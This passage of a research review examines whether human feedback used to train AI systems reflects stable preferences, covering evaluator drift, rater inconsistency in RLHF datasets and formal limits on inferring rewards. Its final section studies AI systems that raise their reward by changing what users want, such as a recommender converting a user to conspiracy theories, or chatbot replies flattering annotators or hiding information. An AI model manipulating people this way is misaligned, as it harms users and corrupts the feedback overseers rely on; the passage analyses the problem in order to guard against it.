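Ji and Chen keep the live phase and replace the imitation. They divide the recording into clips of three images, with one score per clip, and slide a window of ten clips (5 seconds) along it. Within each window, their program compares every pair of clips and labels the one with the higher score as preferred. If the scores differ by less than 5% of the range, it records no preference. It then trains a reward model on these labels with the Bradley–Terry formula.

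Each window contains 45 pairs, so a 10-minute session of about 1,200 clips yields about 53,600 labels. Because the windows overlap, only about 10,800 of the pairs are distinct. All the labels come from the original 1,200 scores, so the method creates more training examples but adds no information about what the person wants.

Behaviour that appears in more than one period links the comparisons from those periods. In the robot's early scores, the middle action is 3 points better than the worst, and in its later scores, the best is 2 points better than the middle one. Together, these differences give the full order, even though the robot never tried the best and worst actions in the same period. If it had dropped the middle action before discovering the best one, no comparison would have linked the two periods, and a reward model's full ranking would have been only a guess based on similarities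 between actions.

In a second version, Ji and Chen pool the evaluators. They train one reward model per person, and all 50 models vote on each pair. If 30 vote for clip A, 10 for clip B and 10 for neither, A's label is (30 + 5)/50 = 0.7. They then train a final reward model on these averages.

After the live phase, the agents trained without people for another 15 minutes on bowling and 50 minutes on each maze task. Ji and Chen compared their two versions with GUIDE's imitation of raw scores. They also reported results for the 15 evaluators who had done best on a set of cognitive tests. Guidance from these evaluators had produced better agents in the earlier study.

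| Evaluators | Comparisons from one person | Comparisons with voting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best 15 | Better than GUIDE on all three tasks | Best on all three tasks |
| All 50 | Slightly worse than GUIDE on the treasure hunt | Best on all three tasks |

On the two maze tasks, voting beat a detailed reward that experts wrote by hand. Compared with voting, training one model on everyone's comparisons worked better on bowling but worse on the mazes.

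### Drift or carelessness?

Ji and Chen argue that evaluators become more demanding, first rewarding an agent for exploring and later penalising it for not heading to the goal. To test this, they used an image-recognition network to turn each clip into a list of numbers, then plotted the clips on a flat map with similar ones close together. Neighbouring clips often had very different scores, and for most evaluators the map showed no clear pattern, although this was less obvious for bowling. For one evaluator, they also took eight clips per task and paired each with the most similar clip at least 100 time steps away. The paired clips looked nearly identical but had very different scores.

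This shows that the scores are inconsistent, but not that the evaluator's standard drifted. A bored evaluator who moves the mouse at random would produce the same scattered map. An evaluator who reacts more slowly than the program assumes would too, because GUIDE uses the same delay for everyone and would attach some scores to the wrong clip. The clips may also leave out something the evaluator remembers, such as whether the agent has already searched a corridor.

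Drift and carelessness should produce different patterns of disagreement. If the evaluator's standard drifts, scores for similar clips should differ more the further apart the clips are in time, and if the standard is rising, the later clip should score lower. Disagreement caused by carelessness should be about as large after 5 seconds as after 5 minutes and should go in either direction. Ji and Chen looked only at similar clips that were far apart in time, and they don't report which clip in each pair scored lower.

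Their best evidence is that the agents performed worse when the program compared clips from the whole session instead of using a sliding window. If the scoring errors were independent, distant comparisons should have been as reliable as nearby ones, so the result suggests that the errors persist over time, which is evidence against the noise part of the fixed-reward assumption. But errors can also persist without a change in the evaluator's standard, as when a tired evaluator leaves the mouse in one place for a minute.

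The results for different evaluators suggest that standards drift and that some scoring is random. Short windows correct for slow drift but not for random scoring, and on the treasure hunt they helped the 15 best evaluators but not the full group. Voting, which can average out one person's carelessness, removed this disadvantage. Researchers could measure drift separately by replaying a recorded clip to evaluators after ten seconds and again after eight minutes, and comparing how much the score changes.

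Another way to limit drift is to remind people of their earlier standard. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), the screen shows each new attempt beside four that the user has already scored. Users can revise the old scores and skip attempts that are hard to judge. In a small test, a simulated robot used about 300 scores to learn to press a button.

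### Corrections instead of scores

*Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (Wout, Scholten and colleagues, 2019) asks the trainer for a direction instead of a score. Its method, Gaussian Process Coach, extends a different algorithm also called COACH (Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans). The trainer watches the agent and tells it to increase or decrease its action, such as the force on a cart. The advice is meant to be relative to the agent's current action, so a trainer who wants a force of 5 says "increase" when the agent applies 3 and "decrease" when it applies 6, even though the target hasn't changed.

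The method uses two Gaussian processes. One predicts the right action for each situation, and the other predicts the trainer's advice for each situation and action. After a correction, the new action is

new action = old action ± (σ_p + σ_h + c)

where σ_p and σ_h are the uncertainties of the two models and c is a small constant. Suppose the agent applies a force of 3, the uncertainties are 2 and 0.95, and c is 0.05. After "increase", the force rises by 3, to 6. If the uncertainties have fallen to 0.6 and 0.55 by the next correction, "decrease" lowers the force by 1.2, to 4.8.

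The rule assumes that trainers make coarse corrections first and fine ones later. Steps stay large when repeated advice in one direction moves the agent to actions it hasn't tried, where σ_h is high. If the advice alternates, the agent stays among familiar actions, where σ_h is low, and the steps shrink. The program thus treats contradictory advice as a sign that the agent is near its target. If the trainer has instead chosen a new, distant target, the first few steps towards it will be too small.

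Wout and colleagues also assume that newer advice is better. An ordinary Gaussian process would average the old action with the corrected one, which slows learning, so once σ_p is low enough, their program replaces the most similar old example with the correction. This lets the agent follow a trainer who changes their mind, but it also lets a careless correction replace good advice.

In simulations with up to 20% wrong advice, Gaussian Process Coach generally learned faster than the older algorithm. Four human teachers got similar results from both on two balancing tasks, but much better results from the new method on landing a simulated spacecraft, where the older algorithm failed. The wrong advice in the simulations was random, so they tested how well the method handles random errors but not teachers whose standards shift. People also adapted to the algorithms, repeating a correction when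 the agent's response seemed too small.

### Criteria that change during grading

A trainer's standard can shift even when the agent isn't learning. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) describe "criteria drift" among people who grade the output of language models. They watched nine experienced developers use EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic tests for that output. In the main task, a model extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The developers marked its outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen looked for tests that agreed with their marks.

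The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered many of them while grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output. Some also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. Another, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," noticed that some outputs listed "#Nike" and others "Nike", and had to work out whether names from hashtags should count at all.

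One developer twice gave an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades. So consistent grades don't prove that a person's standard is stable, because people may remember their earlier grades and stick to them. A system that penalises inconsistency would encourage this and hide changes in their standards that the designer needs to know about.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because people adapt them to whatever the model produces. Their sessions lasted about an hour, so they could not test this. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues later asked experts and lay users in nutrition and mathematics teaching to write criteria before and after seeing a model's answer (*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, 2024). The criteria changed, and the different groups' criteria became more alike, because everyone drew on features of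 the answer they had seen.

That convergence may have occurred because the answer reminded people of things they already cared about, or because it drew their attention to whatever it happened to contain. To find out which, one could show two groups different answers first and then give both groups the full set. If their final criteria match, they have probably learned something general. If each group keeps the criteria that its first answers suggested, the order of presentation has shaped what they want.

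### When the latest answer should count most

A change of scale keeps the options in the same order, whereas learning usually reorders them. Suppose all five entities in output X are proper nouns, four of the five in Y are, and only one in Z is. Only X passes the strict proper-noun rule, while both X and Y pass the relaxed one. X is still at least as good as Y, and Y is still better than Z, so only the pass mark has moved. But if a developer decides that hashtags are unacceptable and X contains one, X may fall below Y.

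A fixed reward can accommodate a change of scale if the model includes a moving baseline:

y = f(x) − b(t) + ε

This model adds one term, b(t), to the usual rating model to represent the trainer's standard at time t. If attempt A scored 80 and attempt B scored 60 in the first minute, and A scores 50 in the tenth minute, the model can explain the drop by a stricter standard and predict about 30 for B. It still gives the old comparison between A and B full weight, whereas a kernel that gives old answers less weight would discount that comparison along with the old standard.

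Learning requires a different fix because it makes some old grades wrong. A developer who has just noticed the hashtag problem should regrade the outputs with hashtags and replace their old grades. Fading all the old grades would waste the ones that are still valid. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers who change a marking scheme partway through a pile of essays, then re-mark the earlier ones. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) adds that when people build scoring rules from examples, the rules have to account for every input, not just the ones that prompted a revision.

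A trainer's recent judgements aren't always better, however. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers over several rounds relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references, and their judgements drifted between rounds. If a grader tires, the early grades may be better. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) models experts whose accuracy changes while the correct answers stay the same. A program can check those experts against known outcomes, but it has no such check when the only standard is what the person wants.

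One can still show the person their old and new grades together and ask which should stand. A developer who chooses the new grade and can point to the fault they had missed has probably learned something. The move from "all" to "most" proper nouns is harder to classify, because the developers relaxed the rule after seeing how often the model broke it. If they went back to "all" after seeing outputs from a better model, the relaxed rule would have been a judgement relative to what the model could do at the time, like the praise for the improving dog.

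## People who answer the same question differently

Trainers and graders who shift their standards have usually seen something new in the meantime. Showing a person the same thing twice is a stricter test of the fixed-reward assumption. If someone scores the same chatbot reply 80 today and 30 next week, either one score was an error, or the person's view changed, or the person never had a settled view to report.

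In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research and psychology to argue that many RLHF ratings don't reflect preferences. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions had little to do with the answers they had given months earlier. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and answered anyway. Such an answer is called a non-attitude, and the existence part of the assumption fails for it because there is no number behind the answer.

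Other answers express a preference that the person forms on the spot. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. A patient may accept a treatment with a "90% survival rate" and decline one with a "10% mortality rate", although both describe the same risk. A constructed preference may be sincere, but it depends on how the question is worded.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported a related finding, preference reversals, in 1971. Someone choosing between two gambles takes the safer one but names a higher price for the riskier one. If independent errors caused this, people would reverse in the opposite direction about as often, but they do so less. This imbalance is a problem for programs that pool choices with ratings, because they assume that both come from one hidden function. The problem remains even when each kind of answer is perfectly repeatable.

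### Looking for repeated questions in old data

People are rarely asked the same thing twice in RLHF datasets, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two of these datasets for accidental repeats. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models about subjects of their choice and rated each reply with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The program recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show them the number. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful the same 150 chatbot requests were, from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a question about trafficking children).

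Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 being a perfect match. In PRISM, they accepted pairs of prompts above 0.90. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so they lowered the threshold to 0.70 there. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

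| Dataset | Similar pairs | At least 15 points apart | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% |

They chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores, and they regard a gap that large as more than ordinary noise. But about a third of the values in a bell curve lie more than one standard deviation from the centre, so a rater with a fixed reward and Gaussian errors would fail the test on about a third of pairs. An error of about 8 points per rating is enough to produce the PRISM rate, and 11 or 12 points is enough for the PluriHarms rate. These percentages measure how noisy the ratings are, and ratings based on a fixed reward can be noisy.

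The largest gaps are harder to explain this way. With Gaussian errors of 8 points, a gap of 40 or more should turn up less than once in 683 pairs, but the PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include at least six such gaps. A fixed reward can therefore explain them only if the noise is not Gaussian and occasionally produces very large errors.

The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs one counts. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a wider search in an appendix, in which 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (54.9%) were inconsistent. That figure stays between 54% and 55% as the similarity threshold rises from 0.60 to 1.00. If the test were detecting conflicting answers to the same question, the rate should fall as the questions become more alike. The prompts probably matched but the replies didn't. In PRISM up to four models answer each opening prompt, and a participant who scores a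 good reply 80 and a poor one 30 isn't being inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. That figure is so close to the wider search's rate that it probably has the same flaw.

The narrower set is cleaner but still imperfect. The prompts were identical in 135 of its 136 inconsistent pairs, but only 65 pairs also had identical replies.

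### A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

Forty-four pairs remained when the model also had to be the same. In each pair, one person scored the same reply to the same prompt twice, and the two scores differed by 15 to 90 points, or 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues coded the pairs on five features, including the type of content, the quality of the reply and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. They then sorted the pairs into four classes.

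| Class | Pairs | Average gap | Example, with one person's scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

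They argue that nobody has views about greetings that could justify scores of both 10 and 100. The neutral reply about West can seem balanced or evasive, so its score may depend on which impression comes to mind. The person who gave 47 to a reply that repeated the prompt probably hadn't read the reply.

The 44 pairs can't show how common any of this is, because the researchers selected them for disagreement and don't report how many exact repeats received similar scores. The 44 conflicts would be 73% of the exact repeats if PRISM contained 60, but only 7% if it contained 600. The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the conflicts, but their share of all the answers is unknown.

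The sorting is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues classed all 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 pairs with subjective, value-laden or task-based content. They take this as evidence that their classes reflect real differences. But they called an answer a non-attitude largely because they couldn't imagine a preference about its content, so the pattern was almost bound to appear. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

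Even when a reply is repeated exactly, its context may differ, and leaving out that context can make the ratings look contradictory, as with Alice's thermostat. Participants see an opening reply beside replies from up to three other models, and may rate a plain greeting lower when the one next to it is warmer. After the opening turn, they rate two replies from the same model side by side, so some of the repeats may have been on the screen together. The earlier conversation also matters. One of the 44 pairs is a reply that offered to change the subject during a discussion of slavery, which could be tactful at one moment and evasive at another.

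### Similar wording, different requests

The PluriHarms result comes from only seven pairs of prompts, which nearly all of the 100 raters scored. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the pairs to be equivalent. In each of the other four, they expected people to find one prompt more harmful, for example because it targeted younger children.

The most striking case is a pair of requests for instructions to push up a nuclear reactor's power while overriding its safety systems. One rater scored the first request 100 and the second 0. Across the three equivalent pairs, 70.8% of the scores were within 15 points of each other, 12.5% were 16 to 30 points apart, and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. On the other four pairs, 7.9% of answers put the prompts in the unexpected order by more than 15 points.

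The headline rate of 35.7% overstates the inconsistency because it counts every large gap on all seven pairs. By the definitions in the appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" answers come from people who scored the more harmful prompt clearly higher, as the researchers expected. Without those answers, the rate is about 20%.

It is also debatable whether the paired prompts are equivalent. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms by having a language model write 11 versions of each request, from harmless to plainly harmful, and then keeping at most two versions of any request. Two similar prompts will therefore often be versions that were meant to differ in harmfulness. In one "equivalent" pair, the first prompt asks which degrees are common among senior executives at Goldman Sachs, and the second asks where its chief executive went to college, which is a question about an identifiable person.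 In another pair, both prompts ask how to find weaknesses in an app, but only one adds "without exploiting them".

Raters found the first reactor request more alarming on average, scoring it 79.6 against 64.7 for the second. The first included the phrase "ignoring alarms", which sounds like sabotage, while the second was about maximising power output, which sounds a little more like engineering. Some raters may have responded to the words and others to what the words suggested about the person asking. A 15-point gap may therefore reflect a judgement, though a 100-point gap still looks like a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey with reworded prompts, but it had only 15 participants and two pairs from PluriHarms, too few to distinguish between these explanations.

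### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that inconsistent answers are biased in one direction as well as noisy, so a developer can't correct for them just by collecting more and taking the average. When they split the PluriHarms raters in half by consistency, the less consistent half rated the requests 13.2 points less harmful on average. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and their average score was −0.65. They also report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

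Both results depend on how they measured inconsistency, and here they didn't use repeated or similar questions. They sorted the requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy, then calculated

inconsistency = (variance of a rater's scores within a theme) / (variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores)

A ratio near 0 means the rater treats everything in a theme alike, while a ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme doesn't help predict the rater's scores.

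Suppose one rater gives every request about self-harm 90 and every request about finance 20. Another reads the details and gives the requests in each theme 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, from the mildest to the worst. The blunt rater's ratio is 0 and the careful rater's is about 1, yet both might give the same scores a week later. The difference between them could also explain the leniency. A rater who condemns a whole theme gives high scores even to its mild requests, so their average is higher and their scores vary less than those of a rater who spares the mild requests. The 13.2 points may therefore reflect a difference between blunt and discriminating raters.

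Dropping one half of the raters moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points, because the 13.2-point gap is between the two halves. To test the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and called it harmful if most of them scored it above 50. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. Li and colleagues also deliberately aimed for 64% of the requests to fall in the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift in scores is enough to flip a verdict.

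Ghafouri and colleagues did not retrain a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they call it an open question whether filtering would improve a chatbot. Filtering would probably make a chatbot refuse more, but without a correct answer to compare with, one can't tell whether it removes errors or the ratings of lenient people. Disagreement between raters is a separate problem from one rater's inconsistency.

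Another of their results is a reason not to drop raters. Age, education, politics and personality predicted almost nothing about a rater's inconsistency. In their statistical model, the theme accounted for about half of the remaining variance, and the individual rater for about a ninth. If scores vary mainly because of the theme, a developer would do better to find out why certain themes are hard to judge than to look for bad raters.

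### Asking again after three days

A planned retest avoids most of these difficulties, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small one. In the main study, people compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One reply in each pair was written with access to stored facts about the person, and the other was written without it. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

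| First answer | Comparisons | Preferred the same reply again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Much better" | 46 | 34 (73.9%) |
| "Slightly better" | 29 | 17 (58.6%) |
| All | 75 | 51 (68.0%) |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so these people had some stable preferences, but they changed almost a third of their choices. Some of those changes may have been small, because the scale also allowed "about the same".

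The standard comparison model can account for 68% agreement. If a person picks their usual favourite with probability p each time, two answers agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. But the same figure would appear if people had completely settled preferences on 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin on the other 64%, since 0.36 + 0.64/2 is also 0.68. In the first case every answer says something about what the person wants. In the second, nearly two-thirds of the answers are non-attitudes.

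Telling the two explanations apart would require asking a fourth time, because both predict that the first three answers match on 52% of pairs. The four answers would split two against two on 15% of pairs if p is always 0.8, but on 24% if people toss coins on some pairs and are certain about the rest.

This difference affects how we should judge a reward model. The researchers dropped the "slightly better" answers as too inconsistent and trained a model that predicted 72.8% of the remaining choices, which they describe as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people repeat their own choices. If the coin-toss explanation is right, 73.9% is the highest accuracy possible and the model has almost reached it. A perfect model could predict about 85%, however, if people pick their favourite equally reliably on every pair. The reason for dropping the slight preferences is also weak, because with so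 few comparisons the gap between 58.6% and 73.9% could easily be due to chance.

### Six ways to ask

Some inconsistency may come from how a program asks its questions. Ou and colleagues object that preference-based optimisers assume "a fixed implicit underlying choice function". They compared six answer formats, each with an "I don't know" option, in a study they wrote in 2022 and posted in 2026.

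| Format | What the person does |
| --- | --- |
| One slider | Rates one result at a time |
| Pair | Picks the better of two, or calls them equal |
| Several sliders | Rates several results side by side |
| Strict ranking | Orders several results without ties |
| Ranking with ties | Orders several results and may call some equal |
| Ranking with distances | Places several results on labelled levels, so that both ties and gaps count |

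Each of the 360 participants used one format. Half helped a program shorten news articles, and half helped it adjust the colours of photographs. A Bayesian optimiser proposed new settings after each answer, for up to 20 rounds per article or photograph.

Ou and colleagues never repeated a question, so they had no direct measure of consistency. Instead, they counted ties and "I don't know" answers, recorded the number of rounds and the time taken, and checked whether people's ratings (or the values the optimiser inferred from their choices) rose during the search. They also scored the summaries and photographs automatically and asked people how satisfied they were.

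The single slider did worst, as people needed more rounds with it than with a pair or several sliders and took longer over each item. Rounds were quickest with pairs. In the text task, people who had to rank without ties ticked "I don't know" roughly six times as often as those who could use ties, which suggests that many "I don't know" answers meant "no difference". In the slider formats, the researchers found no clear difference between choosing the midpoint and ticking "I don't know". A program that treats the midpoint of 50 as moderate liking may therefore be recording the absence of an opinion.

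They recommend ranking with distances, or comparing pairs when speed matters most. They argue that the labelled levels in ranking with distances connect one round to the next and help people remember how they judged earlier results. This format produced the most ties, and in the photograph task it led to higher ratings and inferred values than the alternatives. In the text task, it had no significant advantage over the other two rankings in their table. The automatic scores for the finished summaries and photographs hardly differed between formats. The slider formats used a different optimiser from the rest, so the format may not be the only cause of the differences.

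The study can't detect preference reversals because each person used only one format. Detecting them would require the same people to both rate and compare the same results.

### Can better noise models absorb all this?

A developer can accept every one of these findings and keep a single reward function. Earlier methods already let the noise vary from option to option, or with the person's confidence. One can extend the rating model further:

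y = f(x) + b(r) + c(w) + ε

Here b(r) is the leniency of rater r, c(w) is the effect of the wording w, and the error ε can have a different spread for each rater. To allow for careless answers, one can also assume that a rater sometimes picks a score at random. Suppose a reply receives scores of 80, 78 and 10. If the errors are Gaussian with equal spread, the best estimate is the average, 56. If attentive scores have a typical error of 8 and one answer in five is random, the most probable value is 79, because the 10 is probably a careless answer.

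Comparisons can handle some non-attitudes without any such addition. If people with no opinion choose between two greetings by tossing a coin, each greeting wins half the time and the model correctly learns that they are equally good. Comparisons can also handle constructed preferences. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be defensible.

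They have two replies. The first is that the kinds of answer need different treatment. A non-attitude contains no information and the developer should discard it, while a constructed preference contains information that holds only for a particular wording. A single noise distribution does not distinguish the two. This is a valid objection to a model with one kind of noise, but a model that includes careless answers and an effect of wording already treats them differently. The second reply is that inconsistency tends towards leniency, which ordinary noise models handle badly. The evidence for this is weak because of how they measured inconsistency.

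It is hard to tell from the data which term is responsible. A score of 10 from someone who dislikes a reply looks the same as a score of 10 from someone who wasn't reading. Asking again helps, because dislike should persist and carelessness shouldn't, but it doesn't help with a reaction that occurs every time. If raters always score the first reactor request 15 points higher, the request may really be worse, or its wording may mislead them. Adding 15 to f for that request and subtracting 15 from c leaves every predicted score the same. Repeated ratings can therefore show whether errors are independent, but not whether they average to zero.

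### Why behaviour alone can't reveal the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person by two things that nobody can observe directly. One is a reward function R. The other is a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy π, the action that the person takes in each situation. A pair of planner and reward fits if

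p(R) = π

The theorem says that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes them fit. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Suppose a woman drinks tea every morning although coffee is available. Two descriptions fit her equally well:

- Tea is worth 1 and coffee 0, and she takes the drink with the higher reward.
- Tea is worth 0 and coffee 1, and she takes the drink with the lower reward.

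Watching her for another year won't help, because both descriptions predict tea every day. The theorem already assumes that the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations does not exclude the second description, even though it seems absurd. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so a sensible description and its exact opposite are about equally simple. Some useless descriptions are among the simplest of all, such as the one in which the woman wants nothing and drinks tea regardless.

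They also argue that the true description is probably more complicated than these. It would have to record, for example, how much an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it sways them less for wine. This argument is informal, and the results on simplicity hold only for programming languages that can express the reversals briefly, as ordinary ones can.

A machine that picks the wrong description can do serious damage. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result that, whatever a machine does, there is some reward function by which it falls short by at least half the maximum possible amount. Human behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function, so it can't rule out that one.

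An assumption about how people go wrong makes the question answerable again. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. The comparison model assumes that people pick the better option more often than the worse one, so the woman who always drinks tea must prefer tea. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this assumption too strong, because it leads to wrong conclusions about anyone with a systematic bias, and simplicity alone too weak. Other researchers have made narrower assumptions. Some specify the form of a particular bias, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and estimate its strength together with the reward. Others start from a nearly rational planner and adjust it to fit the person's behaviour.

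Asking people which of their answers were mistakes doesn't avoid the choice, because their judgements of their own values also vary with trivial things like the order of the questions. But people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans share assumptions about what counts as irrational, which a machine might be given.

Ghafouri and colleagues' test of the reactor requests also relies on a normative assumption, that any difference between the two scores is an error. Other assumptions are much easier to defend. Few people would say that a reply is better because it appears on the left of the screen, or that a greeting deserves 10 points on one occasion and 100 on another in the same context.

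Where developers can agree on cases like these, checking for errors is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of the items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. For 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 bill. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to spot someone who answers at random but not to rank the rest. If a rater gives the same answer 70% of the time, an estimate of that rate from 20 repeats has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

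## An assistant that can change what its user wants

In the earlier cases, people changed their answers because they adapted, saw something new or had no settled view, and the change did not improve the machine's score. A chatbot or recommender that deals with the same person for months can affect what that person wants, and its score depends on what they want. For a program that searches for a high score, changing what the person wants may therefore be easier than providing what they already want.

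Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model of this problem. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, in which each action changes the situation and earns a reward from one fixed function. They added the person's state of mind, θ, which covers anything that affects how the person judges an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each state of mind has its own reward function, R_θ. An action a taken in situation s leads to a new situation s′ and a new state of mind θ′ with probability

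T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The model relaxes the fixed-reward assumption. The person still has one reward function at any given moment, but that function can change over time, and the program can cause the change.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a program decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and values the first showing at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further showing at 100. If the program stops, he returns to his former self. Suppose the program adds up the rewards as Bob feels them at the time. Over H steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns

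−100 + 100(H − 1)

This is negative for one step, zero for two and positive for three or more, at which point influencing Bob beats leaving him alone. The total also depends heavily on which Bob judges it, as it does here over ten steps.

| Who judges all ten steps | Total reward for influencing Bob |
| --- | --- |
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 |

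Recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time resemble the middle row, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual form of RLHF to the last row, because annotators judge a reply after reading it. A reply can therefore get a better rating by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is loose. The annotator is usually not the person who will later use the chatbot, so a reply that sways the annotator need not be part of a plan to change a user over months.

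Any reward the program loses at first by influencing someone matters less the further ahead it plans. Carroll and colleagues proved this for simple cases in which the person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first. In these cases, if the program can get more reward per step after changing the person than it ever could without changing them, then over a long enough period every optimal strategy changes them.

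Shortening the program's planning horizon would protect Bob, but it encourages other kinds of influence. Clickbait raises a user's engagement now but erodes their trust later, so a program that plans only one step ahead will choose it. A program with a longer horizon will account for the lost trust and avoid clickbait, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

### Serving the first Bob for ever

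An obvious safeguard is to learn Bob's reward function once, at the start, and always optimize for that one. Any enthusiasm Bob develops later then adds nothing to the program's reward. If Bob is still a sceptic at the start, the program doesn't try to change what he wants.

If the program first encounters Bob after he has become a conspiracy theorist, however, it shows him conspiracy theories at every step. If he somehow recovered, it would convert him again, because it still uses the reward function it learned first. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning the reward at intervals may not help, because the program keeps Bob in the state in which he asks for more conspiracy theories. In their less extreme example, a therapy chatbot learns its reward from a client, Charlie, who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging these patterns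 when he might otherwise have begun to question them.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a similar loss in a model population, where anchoring AI systems more strongly to users' past preferences lowered the users' utility. Quickly updating the systems' estimates of users' preferences could offset part of this loss. This helps when people's values change for reasons of their own, but it helps Bob less because each update would only record the effect of the program's last action.

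Serving someone's initial reward can even push them away from their initial state of mind. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, and an AI assistant could motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and values each step of it at −10. An assistant that serves his initial reward still keeps him writing.

### Eight objectives, and two people with the same numbers

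Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might give the program. Several of them resemble objectives already in use.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts Bob if there are at least three steps |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in a bad state, or pushes Derek into a life he dislikes |
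| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the program | Still pushes Derek, and ignores improvements that only the program could bring about |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with any influence on their state of mind forbidden | Rules out helpful influence, such as good teaching |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Chooses clickbait |
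| Privileged reward | The person in one state of mind that the designer selects | Requires the designer to know which state is right, and can still push Derek |
| ParetoUD | The person in every state of mind they could reach | Often permits nothing except inaction |

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, is the most cautious. It accepts a strategy only if every reachable version of the person likes it at least as much as inaction. Among the strategies that pass, it selects one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. But the sceptical Bob objects to every showing, so only inaction passes.

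Inaction seems right for Bob but wrong for Diana, a second person Carroll and colleagues describe. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once she has exercised, she is glad of it and wants to be nudged even at times when she will be tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. But her rewards and transitions are the same as his, so a rule that uses only those has to treat them alike, whether by influencing both, as real-time reward does, or neither, as ParetoUD does.

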